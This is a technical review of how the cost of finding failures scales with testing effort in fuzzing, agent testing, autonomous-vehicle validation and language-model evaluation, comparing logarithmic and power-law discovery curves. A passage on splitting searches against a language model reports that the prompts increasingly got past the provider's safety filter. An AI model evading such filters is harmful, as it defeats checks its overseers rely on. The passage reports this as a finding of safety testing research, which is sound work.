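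Böhme and Falk found that additional discoveries grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of simulated machines. For the 263 programs, with one to eight machines, a straight line accounted for 98.8% of the variation (R²) in the number of runs that crashed, and for more than 99.5% on two measures of how much code the inputs reached. For the 25 benchmark programs, they simulated up to 256 machines by starting from only one minute of fuzzing, and a straight line accounted for 98.6% of the variation in vulnerabilities found.

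Those are excellent fits, but the bug counts don't show how discovery slows within one program. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run can contribute at most one bug, and the benchmark count includes only one known vulnerability per program. The bug curves therefore show how much longer the first bug takes in some programs than in others, not how much longer a program's tenth bug takes than its ninth. The code measures follow many discoveries within one program, but they count newly reached code rather than bugs.

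The results for AFL were more mixed. On three of the six programs, the number of useful inputs grew with the logarithm of the number of machines, and on the other three it grew even more slowly. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 simulated machines reached no more code than eight. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, AFL suddenly began finding new code faster. Böhme and Falk ran that test for three months and found two straight stretches with different slopes. Random testing would not be expected to speed up like this, but a fuzzer that builds on its own finds can, because one discovery may make others more likely.

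### A "power law" that produces a logarithm

To explain the straight lines, Böhme and Falk considered how the chance of finding a single bug changes as machines are added. The chance stays near zero for many doublings, climbs to near one over the next few, and then stays there. If different bugs' climbs are spread evenly across the doublings, the total number of bugs found rises in a straight line with each doubling.

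They checked this with a simulation. For each bug, they picked a number *X* at random between 0 and 32 and gave one machine a 2^(−*X*) chance of finding the bug within the time limit. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of machines added nearly the same number of bugs to the total found.

Böhme and Falk's simulation spreads the bugs evenly over the logarithm of probability, so there are as many with chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in two million. They call this a power-law distribution and conclude that cost grows exponentially when bug probabilities obey a power law. The distribution is technically a power law, since the density of bugs is proportional to 1/*p*, but it is the borderline case in which the number of bugs found grows logarithmically. Under a Zipf-type law, each step down in probability contains more bugs than the step before,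 so the number found grows as a power of *n* and the cost of a new one rises only polynomially. In the examples above, running 1,000 times as many tests adds about ten classes when each class is half as likely as the one before, but multiplies the number of classes by 100 under the Zipf-type law.

On a logarithmic curve, each new bug can take far less than twice as much testing as the last. Böhme and Falk describe each bug in their simulation as half as likely as the next most common one. That would be about right for 32 bugs, but with 1,000 there are about 31 in every halving of probability. Each doubling of the machines then finds about 31 more bugs, and each new bug takes only about 2% more testing than the last. If each doubling of the tests adds *b* classes, each further class multiplies the total testing by 2^(1/*b*). The growth is exponential in every case, but with a large *b* it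 can take a long time to become a problem.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the rate of new discoveries as *C* × *n*^(−*a*), where *C* is the initial rate and *a* describes how quickly the rate falls. The total number of discoveries grows logarithmically if *a* is exactly 1, grows as *n*^(1 − *a*) if *a* is below 1, and levels off if *a* is above 1. From earlier experiments, they take *a* to be 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for crowds of people who report bugs for rewards. With those values, the fuzzers' total levels off, while the crowd's keeps growing as *n*^0.6. Members of a crowd try different methods and new people join, so a crowd is not equivalent to one fixed random tester. Still, the range of values is a good reason not to assume that growth is always logarithmic.

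### Telling the two apart from data

A logarithmic curve is straight when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and a power-law curve is straight when both axes are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the same two patterns for how an agent's score grows with spending in a review of capability metrics, and warns that sometimes neither holds. A simple check is to count the new failure classes found each time the number of tests doubles. The count stays constant for a logarithmic curve, grows by a constant factor for a power law, and shrinks when the classes are running out.

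The trouble is that a short curve can fit either law. Suppose a tester has found 40 classes after 1,000 tests and 80 after 8,000. Both of these curves pass through the two points:

| Tests run | Logarithmic curve | Power-law curve (exponent 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 53 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 67 | 63 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 64,000 | 120 | 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 | 400 |

Between the two points, the curves never differ by much more than three classes, a gap that chance alone would hide. Gnedin and colleagues show that the variance of the number of classes found is approximately the number of further classes that doubling the tests would add. Here that is 13 to 17, so the standard deviation is about four classes. By 64,000 tests the gap is 40 classes and would be obvious, but a tester who stops at 8,000 has to guess which curve is right. At a million tests, finding the next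 new class would take about 52,000 more tests on the logarithmic curve and 7,500 on the power-law one.

A high R² does not always distinguish logarithmic growth from a power law. Over an eightfold range of *n*, square-root growth would fit a straight line against log *n* with an R² of about 98%, close to the 98.8% that Böhme and Falk report for crashing runs over the same range. Their best fits for code reached have an R² of up to 99.9%, which is consistent only with a logarithm or a very small power of *n*.

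It is better to fit both curves and compare them. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) does this for a different quantity, the prediction error of small language models trained on eight amounts of text. In one case, a logarithmic curve did better than a power law on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters (58.5 against 71.9, where lower is better), even though the power law had an R² of 0.965. When the researchers left out one amount of text at a time and predicted its error from the others, the power law came within two standard deviations for at most two of the eight.

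The tester also can't reliably infer the growth curve from how often each failure has occurred so far. *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* (2014) notes that growth depends mainly on the rarest types, where the different versions of Zipf's law differ. It shows that a power law in the observed counts does not produce an exact power law in the growth curve.

The shape of the discovery curve also depends on how failures are grouped. *ProbeAgent* sorted one set of 961 failures into 505 groups with its full method, but into only 23 when it left out a check on how similar the members of each group were. With 505 groups, more than half of the failures would have been new when they appeared, so the curve would still be climbing steeply. With 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures, the curve would probably look almost flat.

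### What a better tester changes

Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter about their results, and several replied that the law describes a fixed fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, for example, wrote that the difficulty of individual bugs is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can cut the cost "by orders of magnitude". This is consistent with the formulas, because each *p*ᵢ depends on how the tester generates test cases as well as on the program or agent, so a better generator gives the same bug a higher probability.

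How much a new method helps depends on which failure classes it makes more likely. Making every class ten times as likely has the same effect as running ten times as many tests, and it shifts the curve to the left. In the halving example, this adds about 3.3 classes at any number of tests, and each new class still takes twice as many tests as the last. In the power-law example, it multiplies the number of classes found by about 4.6. A method that mainly helps with rare classes also changes the shape of the curve, which matters more in a long search. Lohn and Jackson compare a tester that works ten times faster with one whose discovery rate falls more slowly. The faster tester may lead at first, but the other always overtakes it eventually.

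If the number of failure classes found grows logarithmically with testing effort, a method that leads by one or two classes at the end of a long test may need far less effort to find the same failures. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing how long two fuzzers take to find the same bugs.

Extra machines can help a guided search less than the rescaled logs suggest. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers in parallel. When the fuzzers didn't share the useful inputs they found, they gained little more from extra machines than fuzzers without any feedback did. They gained far more when they shared one pool of inputs. Random testing doesn't have this problem because it doesn't reuse inputs from earlier tests.

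### From programs to agents

The basic formulas apply to random testing of an agent at least as well as to fuzzing. If nobody retrains the agent during the test, its failure probabilities stay the same, whereas those of a guided fuzzer change with every input it saves. Known failures are therefore no harder to find again late in the search than early on, while new ones become harder to find. The logarithmic shape can't be assumed for agents, because it depends on how the probabilities of the failure classes are spread, and that spread may be very different in a neural network than in a program written by people.

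Measuring that spread is harder for agents because tests take longer. Böhme and Falk chose OSS-Fuzz programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs a second, or over 20 million in six hours. Kang and colleagues ran only 2,377 random tests in 12 hours in CARLA and found about six behaviour clusters, far too few to tell a logarithm from a power law.

Agents also change between tests when developers retrain them, and data from software suggest how this affects the curve. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* covers about 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions on 878 projects whose code kept changing. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of the projects in their first session and in 20% in their second. If the curve were logarithmic, the rate would fall in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, reaching about 1.4% by the 26th and 0.04% by the 1,000th. The actual rate was 4.9% in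 the 26th session and then stayed near 2% for more than 2,000 sessions. New code probably explains much of this, since in earlier work that the paper cites, recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Testers could likewise keep finding new failures at a steady rate in an agent that developers keep retraining, even if new failures in any single version would become much harder to find.

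For language-model agents, there are large collections of failures but few discovery curves. *ProbeAgent*, which aimed to find as many distinct kinds of failure as possible within a budget, reports 1,244 failures in 565 groups, 361 of which contain a single failure. The large number of single-failure groups suggests that many more groups remain to be found, but the totals do not show how quickly the groups appeared. The totals also combine searches of 22 different agent set-ups, and each search chose its tasks partly in response to earlier failures, so the formula for random testing would not apply. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) reports a curve with an exponent of about 0.69, but for language-model testers looking for problems in chatbots rather than agents.

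In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) propose that, within a fixed area of use such as contract review, the number of kinds of language-model failure found grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. They present this as an assumption and note that Zipf-type frequencies would lead to a power law instead. They calibrate the logarithmic law with published lists of 8 to 20 error categories, drawn from about 10,000 to 300,000 failures. They calculate from their most cautious estimate that finding five more kinds of failure would take about 15 times as many failures.

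That factor of 15 depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Their estimate corresponds to about 17 categories in 10,000 failures, and a power law with an exponent of 0.31 passes through the same point. On that curve, finding five more categories would take only about 2.3 times as many failures. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that each list gives only an endpoint, and they say the missing experiment is to take samples of increasing size from the failures in one area of use and count the distinct kinds in each.

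## How the shape and size of the search space affect the cost

How fast a discovery curve flattens depends on how common each failure class is. Under random testing, a class's frequency is the share of the search space (all the test cases the tester might draw) that it fills. A failure that needs one unusual condition may fill a sizable part of that space, while one that needs ten at once fills almost none.

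### From failure rate to first failure

With a failure rate of *r*, random testing takes 1/*r* tests on average to find the first failure, but the number varies a lot between searches. It follows a geometric distribution (Merkel, 2005, *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*), and its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, half of all searches find a failure within about 700 tests, but one in 20 takes more than 3,000.

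Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) provide figures to check this against in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran 100,000 random tests on each of four agents, then separately measured how many random tests it took to find a first failure, averaged over 20 searches.

| Agent's task | Numbers in a test case | Failures in 100,000 tests | 1/*r* | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
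| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 226 | 442 | 492 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 | 164 | 610 | 533 |
| Rocking a car up a hill | 2 | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177 |
| Walking (humanoid) | 47 | 112 | 893 | 1,261 |

An average over only 20 searches is typically off by about 22%, so the measurements fit the formula reasonably well, even for the humanoid.

The formula also means that every improvement to an agent increases the number of tests needed in the next campaign, and halving the failure rate doubles it. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes the same problem for training data, where a car encounters fewer dangerous situations to learn from as it becomes safer.

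The number of dimensions, meaning the separate numbers that make up a test case, is a poor guide to how rare failures are. The humanoid's test cases have 47 dimensions and the hill-climbing car's have only two, yet the humanoid fails twice as often. The test cases for Kang and colleagues' three agents had 2, 15 and 66 dimensions, and the failure rate rose with the number of dimensions. These agents differ in many other ways, so the figures show only that extra dimensions don't necessarily make failures rare, not that they make failures more common.

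### How many conditions must hold together

Suppose a driving agent fails only when the rain is heavy and a pedestrian steps out late, and each condition covers a fifth of its variable's range. A random test meets both conditions with probability 1/5 × 1/5, so finding the failure takes 25 tests on average. With five such conditions it takes 5⁵, or 3,125 tests, and with ten it takes about 9.8 million.

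Settings that have no effect on the failure don't change the number of random tests needed to find it. The two-condition failure takes 25 random tests whether a test case has two settings or 66. This is an advantage over testing every combination, which would take 9.8 million test cases to finish for ten settings with five values each, even if only two of the settings mattered.

A failure also takes more tests to find when its conditions are narrower. If each condition covers a tenth of its range instead of a fifth, a five-condition failure takes 100,000 tests instead of 3,125. These counts apply when the tester draws each setting independently. If the test cases come from recorded traffic, heavy rain and slow traffic may often occur together, and a failure that needs both will be easier to find than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

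However, extra settings create more combinations that could fail. Twenty settings form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four. Each added condition makes a failure five times rarer, but at first the number of possible combinations grows about as fast. If a constant share of the combinations caused failures, there would be more failure classes at each step down in rarity, and the discovery curve would follow a power law rather than a logarithm. Real agents may not behave like this, because their weaknesses may repeatedly involve the same few settings.

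### Failures that need a sequence of events

Each added time step multiplies the number of possibilities in the same way. Suppose the tester can apply one of four disturbances at each of ten steps, and the agent fails under only one sequence of disturbances. There are 4¹⁰ sequences, so random testing needs about a million episodes to find the failure.

Again, the number of episodes needed depends only on the steps that matter to the failure. If the failure needs a particular disturbance at each of three fixed steps, finding it takes 4³, or 64, episodes. If the three disturbances must come in a row but can start at any of eight points, finding it takes only about eight episodes. A longer episode can therefore make a failure easier to find, although it also takes longer to run.

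Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats the choice of disturbances as a sequential decision problem. The tester trains a second agent, an adversary, to choose each disturbance based on what has happened so far, instead of drawing the whole sequence in advance. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the adversary adds noise to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it.

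The adversary learns from a reward with two parts. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the noise it added, so less probable noise earns a lower reward. If the episode ends without a collision, it also receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the two vehicles. In principle, the adversary should learn to produce the most probable noise that still causes a collision.

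The saving comes from not having to guess the entire sequence at once. In the example with four disturbances and ten steps, a tester who learned after each step whether the choice was right would need at most 40 tries instead of a million. Real hints are much vaguer. The closest distance shows that a sequence nearly worked, but not which step to change. (Multilevel splitting, which restarts the search from episodes that came close to failing, relies on the same kind of hint.)

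Warner and colleagues compared AST with random noise and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on the noise that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new noise from the model, and repeats. After training, the three methods performed as follows.

| Method | Episodes | Share ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
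| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

AST appears more than 20 times as efficient at finding collisions, but the collisions it found were very similar, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. When they clustered 300 of them, they found just three patterns. The trained adversary also caused a collision in every episode when they moved the cut-in point five metres in either direction. It is therefore excellent for reproducing a known failure but of doubtful use for finding new ones.

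The AST collisions also required far less probable noise, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491 for DiFS. The noise in DiFS's collisions was about as probable as ordinary random noise. DiFS found more varied and more realistic failures, but at a higher cost. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, so each collision that the planner could have avoided cost about $0.93 to find.

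### Blocks, strips and points

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes a program's faults by their failure rate and failure pattern, both of which are fixed but unknown before testing. The failure pattern is where the failing inputs lie and what shapes they form. Researchers usually sort these patterns into compact blocks, long thin strips and scattered points.

A test case with two settings can be plotted as a point in a square with sides of length 1. Failing test cases could fill 1% of the square as a 0.1 by 0.1 block, a vertical strip 0.01 wide, or 25 small squares with sides of 0.02. (*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) also uses 25 small regions to simulate the point pattern, in which failures are scattered.) In all three cases, random testing takes 100 tests on average to hit a failure, because only the total failing area matters.

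The shape matters once the tester arranges the tests. A regular grid of ten rows and ten columns has a point inside the block wherever the block lies, so it always finds the block within 100 tests, and within about 50 on average. But the grid has only ten different horizontal positions, so the strip falls between them nine times out of ten. A tester who expected a vertical strip would do better to give all 100 tests different horizontal positions.

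Some evidence suggests that blocks and strips of failing inputs are common in ordinary software. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites several studies of numerical programs in which failing inputs tended to lie next to each other. In one of these studies, of nuclear reactor control functions, this was true of virtually every fault. For agents, Lin and colleagues found both blocks and scattered points.

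### Spreading the tests apart

If failing test cases lie together, so do passing ones, and a test right next to one that passed will probably pass too. Adaptive random testing therefore spreads its tests out. The original version, which Chen and colleagues describe, works like this:

1. Run one random test case.
2. Draw a fixed number of random candidates, for example ten.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest test case already run.
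4. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest, discard the others, and return to step 2.

On 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, this method usually needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. Other ways of spreading tests gave similar reductions, none much larger than 50%.

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, considered a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failing region but not its location. They proved that even this tester, who knows more than adaptive random testing assumes, can't reduce the expected number of tests before the first failure by more than half.

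A short calculation confirms the bound. Without any clue to the location, every test case has the same chance *r* of failing. However the tester arranges *n* tests, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most *nr*, so the chance that they all pass is at least 1 − *nr*. The expected number of tests is the sum of these chances for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Stopping the sum at *n* = 1/*r*, where 1 − *nr* reaches zero, gives at least

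(1/*r* + 1)/2

tests, compared with 1/*r* for random testing. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 50.5 tests instead of 100. The grid in the previous example achieves exactly this for the block, so nobody can improve on the bound in general.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the whole discovery curve, provided that finding one failure class gives no clue to where the others are. After *n* tests, the chance of having found a class with probability *p* is at most *np*, or 1 if *np* exceeds 1. For the three invented agents of the previous section, spreading 1,000 tests could raise the expected number of classes found from 63 to at most 100 when all classes are equally likely, from 57 to at most 64 under the power law, and from 8.0 to at most 8.6 when the probabilities halve. The gain cannot exceed 58%, and it is smallest where new failures already take the most tests to find.

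Spreading tests also takes computing time. With ten candidates per test, choosing 10,000 tests requires about 500 million distance calculations. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, tried the method on 3,727 altered programs and concluded that this overhead probably rules it out in most situations. On one small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* proves more generally that even the most effective systematic method becomes less efficient than random testing once its analysis takes too long per test.

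The bound means that spreading tests out can at best halve the number needed, so it saves time only if choosing a test takes less time than running and judging one. This condition was a serious obstacle for programs that run in microseconds. It is much less of one for agents, because 10,000 episodes of 20 seconds each take more than two days, and half a billion distance calculations add little to that.

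The number of dimensions is a bigger difficulty when testing agents. Irrelevant settings don't slow random testing down, but they affect the distances between test cases. Two test cases can be far apart because they differ in 45 irrelevant settings, yet be nearly identical in the two that matter. Lin and colleagues' own spreading method produced clearly more dispersed tests than random testing for agents with two or four dimensions. For the 47-dimensional humanoid, the method's average advantage on the main measure was smaller than the variation between its runs.

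### Using a guess about where failures lie

To cut the number of tests by more than half, a tester needs some information about where the failures are. Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, gets this from common sense about the task. It spreads tests out but tries the hardest-looking cases first, such as a pole that starts far from upright. It found the first failure after an average of 63 tests for the pole, 70 for the spacecraft, 444 for the car and 525 for the humanoid. The first three averages are 75% to 89% below 1/*r*, a much larger reduction than spreading alone could achieve. The humanoid's is 41% below, which is within the limit for spreading alone.

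A guess about where failures lie need not be exact. Lin and colleagues expected the car to fail when it started at the bottom of the valley, at about −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 0, and most failures were near −0.3. But a bad guess can be much worse than none. G-Model tends to generate test cases at the edges of the search space, while the car's failures lie towards the middle. Random testing needed about 2,200 tests to find a failure. Of 20 G-Model searches, one found a failure after 23,851 tests, and the other 19 found none in 100,000 tests each.

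Testers can also remove parts of the space. Halving the range of each of ten settings makes the space 1,024 times smaller, and a failure that lies entirely in the remaining part becomes 1,024 times easier to find. But testing the smaller space will never find a failure that requires a value from a discarded half. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that searches for driving failures often rely on a few hand-picked variables because they scale poorly to the full movements of many vehicles. To avoid invalid test cases in their hill-climbing task, Kang and colleagues mutated the car's starting position but kept its starting speed fixed.

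Running half of the tests on the restricted space and half on the full one guards against a wrong guess about where the failures are. This at most doubles the number of tests needed to find any failure compared with random testing, and it keeps most of the reduction in tests when the guess is right.

### Re-weighting traffic to test driverless cars

Re-weighting keeps the whole space but samples the dangerous parts more often. To estimate how often the agent would fail in normal use, testers have to correct for this. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one in 10,000 ordinary drives and testers make it happen in one in 100 test drives. Each crash after such a cut-in counts as a hundredth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right crash rate on average as long as every situation that could cause a crash keeps some chance of occurring.

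Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to do this. The surrounding vehicles drive normally, except that at critical moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train such traffic because very few moments of a drive affect whether a crash happens. In a related task, where the only aim was to cause crashes, it made no progress. The "dense" version discarded the uncritical moments, which were 99.3% of all steps, and learned successfully from the rest.

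The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate on a simulated three-lane motorway to within about 30%. The distances are calculated from the test counts.

| Length of each test | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction | Total distance in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 40 million km |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 50 million km |
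| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 38 million km |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 43 million km |

In normal traffic, making each test longer reduces the number of tests needed but hardly changes the total distance. The reduction is smallest for the longest tests, probably because the corrections for successive manoeuvres multiply, which makes some crashes count far more than others.

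These factors describe the number of tests needed to measure a crash rate, which differs from the number needed to find a crash. On a two-lane road, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in normal traffic, occurring about once every 310 tests instead of once every 6.3 million. Estimating the crash rate took only 2,100 times fewer tests, because the crashes in trained traffic were weighted unequally and about 290 of them were needed to match the precision of 30 from normal traffic.

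Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates settled after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic, over 100,000 times as many. But they had simplified the traffic model for these trials to keep the number of laps manageable. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the trials could not reveal failures of its cameras or other sensors. None of the counts include the training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

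Even perfect re-weighting would not stop the discovery curve from flattening. The ideal sampler for measuring a crash rate would make every test end in a crash, with each kind of crash in its natural proportion. If one test in a million normally crashes, and one rare kind makes up a thousandth of the crashes, the sampler would find that kind in 1,000 tests instead of a billion. But it would make every kind more likely by the same factor, so the curve would only shift to the left.

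A learned sampler can also miss failures. Feng and colleagues warn that if the learned traffic policy is trained on data it collects itself, and that data lacks a manoeuvre that leads to a crash, the tests may never produce that crash, and the estimated crash rate will be too low. They therefore collected the data with a separate, fixed policy that mostly followed normal driving. Their tests varied the road layout and the other vehicles, but not conditions such as weather.

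Several of the same researchers have since built the approach into a proposed safety assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one test that measures the crash rate in re-weighted traffic and another that checks basic skills such as responding to a cut-in. *Part II* (2026) reports a track trial with various crashes, including one where the car had right of way but could have avoided the collision by acting earlier.

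The skills test sorts situations into five levels of risk and skips the lowest, where the car needs to do little or nothing, and the highest, where a crash is unavoidable. Skipping the lowest level avoids many tests that a competent car would pass. But Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of driverless-car crashes involve no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The crash-rate test includes easy situations but uses a model of human driving to decide which moments are critical. A car that fails where a human would have no trouble may therefore crash no more often in the re-weighted traffic than in normal traffic, so finding that failure would take about as many tests as it would with random testing.

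## How the feedback from each test affects the cost

Random testing chooses each test case without using earlier results. Most other methods use a feedback signal, which is information from one episode that helps choose the next. Good feedback can cut the search for a very rare failure from a million episodes to a few thousand, but poor feedback can make the search slower than random testing.

### Pass/fail and graded feedback

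The simplest feedback from a test is the oracle's verdict, pass or fail. Suppose a parking agent fails on one layout in a million. After 100,000 passes, the tester knows that those layouts are safe but knows almost nothing about where the failures are. Chen and Merkel's bound from the previous section applies, so finding the first failure will take at least half a million tests on average, however the tester arranges them.

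Pass/fail feedback becomes more useful once the tester finds a failure. The tester can then make small changes to the failing layout, and many of the altered layouts will probably fail too. But they will often fail in the same way, so making these changes reduces the cost of finding the next failure much more than the cost of finding the next failure class.

Graded feedback is a number that differs between passing episodes. For the parking agent, it could be the smallest gap between its car and any other. If the agent passes with a centimetre to spare, a slightly harder version of the layout might make it fail, so that layout is a better one to alter than one where the agent has a metre to spare. The number usually requires no extra simulation, because the simulator already tracks where the cars are. Many testers use the agent's reward instead, since every reinforcement learning task has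 one.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting shows how much a graded score can save. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. With the smallest gap as the score, it works like this:

1. Run 1,000 random test cases and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Find the gap that separates the closest 100 cases from the rest, say 60 cm. About one random test in ten comes closer than this.
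3. Discard the other 900 cases and replace them with copies of the closest 100.
4. Change each copy slightly at random and run it. If the gap is still below 60 cm, keep the change, and otherwise undo it. (The tester also undoes some changes that lead to less likely test cases, so that the sample stays representative of all cases below 60 cm.)
5. Find the closest 100 cases in the new sample. They might all be below 35 cm, which becomes the next threshold.
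6. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, which is a collision.

The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

*P*(collision) = *P*(below 60 cm) × *P*(below 35 cm, given below 60 cm) × …

If each stage has a probability of 0.1, six stages can reach a failure that has a one-in-a-million probability. At 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 6,000 runs, while random testing needs about a million to find one such failure. The last stage also produces about 100 failing cases, although many will be near-copies.

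Making the failure ten times rarer adds one stage of 1,000 runs, whereas random testing would need nine million more runs. For common failures, the stages take more runs than random testing. A failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes three stages, or 3,000 runs, while random testing would find it after about 1,000.

Splitting also estimates how likely the failure is. If the runs within a stage were independent, the estimate from six stages would typically be off by about 23%, and random testing would need about 18 million runs to be as accurate. The real error is larger because altered copies resemble each other.

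*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) scores simulated drives by how close they come to breaking a traffic rule. It replaces a low-scoring drive with a copy of a better-scoring one, then simulates the copy again from partway through. This works without altering the copy's starting conditions when chance events during the drive can change the outcome.

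### Splitting on real systems

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. The tests were ten-second simulated motorway scenes with five other vehicles and changing weather. Each scene's score was its shortest time to collision, and a score below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. Failures occurred in about one scene in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles.

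For events rarer than about 1 in 1,000, splitting estimated the probability more precisely than random testing with the same number of runs. It cut the variance by at most a factor of ten, so random testing would have needed up to ten times as many runs to be as precise. For more common events, random testing did better. Splitting helped far less here than in the one-in-a-million example, partly because OpenPilot's failures were a hundred times more common.

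The failures formed four clusters, which combined bright sun or rain with a small or large speed difference between the vehicles. Norden and colleagues caution that the kinds of failure splitting can find depend on the number of samples and on how freely the altered copies can move through the search space.

Splitting also works on language models if the tester can find a suitable score. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model write at extreme length. They scored each response by its number of tokens and counted 20,000 or more as a failure. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. The search took 3,700 runs (1,000 in the first stage and 900 in each of the other three) and gave an estimated failure probability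 of 3.35 in 10,000. About a third of the final sample reached 20,000 tokens, whereas 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such response.

This was an unusually easy case for splitting because the score measured exactly the quantity that defined the failure. The prompts were artificial strings of about 40 tokens, so the probability does not describe ordinary use. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them at first but about 30% by the fourth stage, so part of the search's progress came from getting past the filter.

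A search through text can also fail to get started. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often small models choose particular next tokens whose probabilities are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, existing searches through the input text often found no input that produced them and estimated the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the model's activations, the continuously varying numbers it computes internally. This avoids many of the zero estimates but requires access to the model's internals. It also finds activations rather than prompts, so a tester who wants a failing input to show developers still has to find one.

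### What a graded score must satisfy

For splitting to work, the score has to cross its final threshold exactly when the agent fails. The gap between cars works for collisions, but not for a car that circles its target until time runs out, because shrinking gaps don't lead to that failure. The score also has to differ between passing cases. If nearly all of them tie, no threshold can select the 10% closest to failure. Eshra and colleagues note that even a smaller number of ties can bias the estimated probability. Similar test cases also need similar scores, or altering a near miss would be no better than drawing a new case at random.

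Most importantly, a better score has to mean a better chance of reaching a failure. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that the ideal score is the probability of eventually failing from the current state, known as the committor function. Computing it is usually much harder than the original problem, and *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) calls this computationally intractable for large systems. Testers therefore have to approximate it, for example with a distance or the output of a learned failure predictor. The 2026 paper also says that the choice of score largely determines how efficient the method is.

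The estimated probability is right on average with almost any score, but a poor score makes individual estimates vary more, and a very bad one can make splitting less precise than random testing. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes an artificial example in which the score leads the search away from the most likely failures. The search reaches some much rarer failures, stops there, and severely underestimates the total probability. Over 100 repetitions the estimates formed two separate groups, but a single run would show no sign of the problem.

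A score can cause a tester to miss whole failure classes in the same way. In the six-stage example, every case after the first stage descends from 100 of the original 1,000. If the only layout near a second failure class had a gap of 70 cm, the tester would discard it at the first threshold, and later stages would probably never return to it. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that using a single score introduces a bias and suggest using several.

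### How MDPFuzz uses reward and novelty

Splitting requires a carefully controlled sample because it has to estimate a probability. A fuzzer that only needs to find failures can use feedback more loosely. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines the agent's reward with a measure of how new each episode looks. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out its procedure:

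1. Draw a pool of random starting cases. Run each one twice, the second time with a tiny change, and record the difference in reward as the case's sensitivity.
2. Select a case from the pool, choosing more sensitive cases more often.
3. Mutate the case and run it.
4. If the agent fails, record the failure. If it passes, add the mutated case to the pool if it earned less reward than the case it came from, or if the agent passed through unfamiliar states.
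5. Measure the sensitivity of any case added to the pool, which takes another run, and return to step 2.

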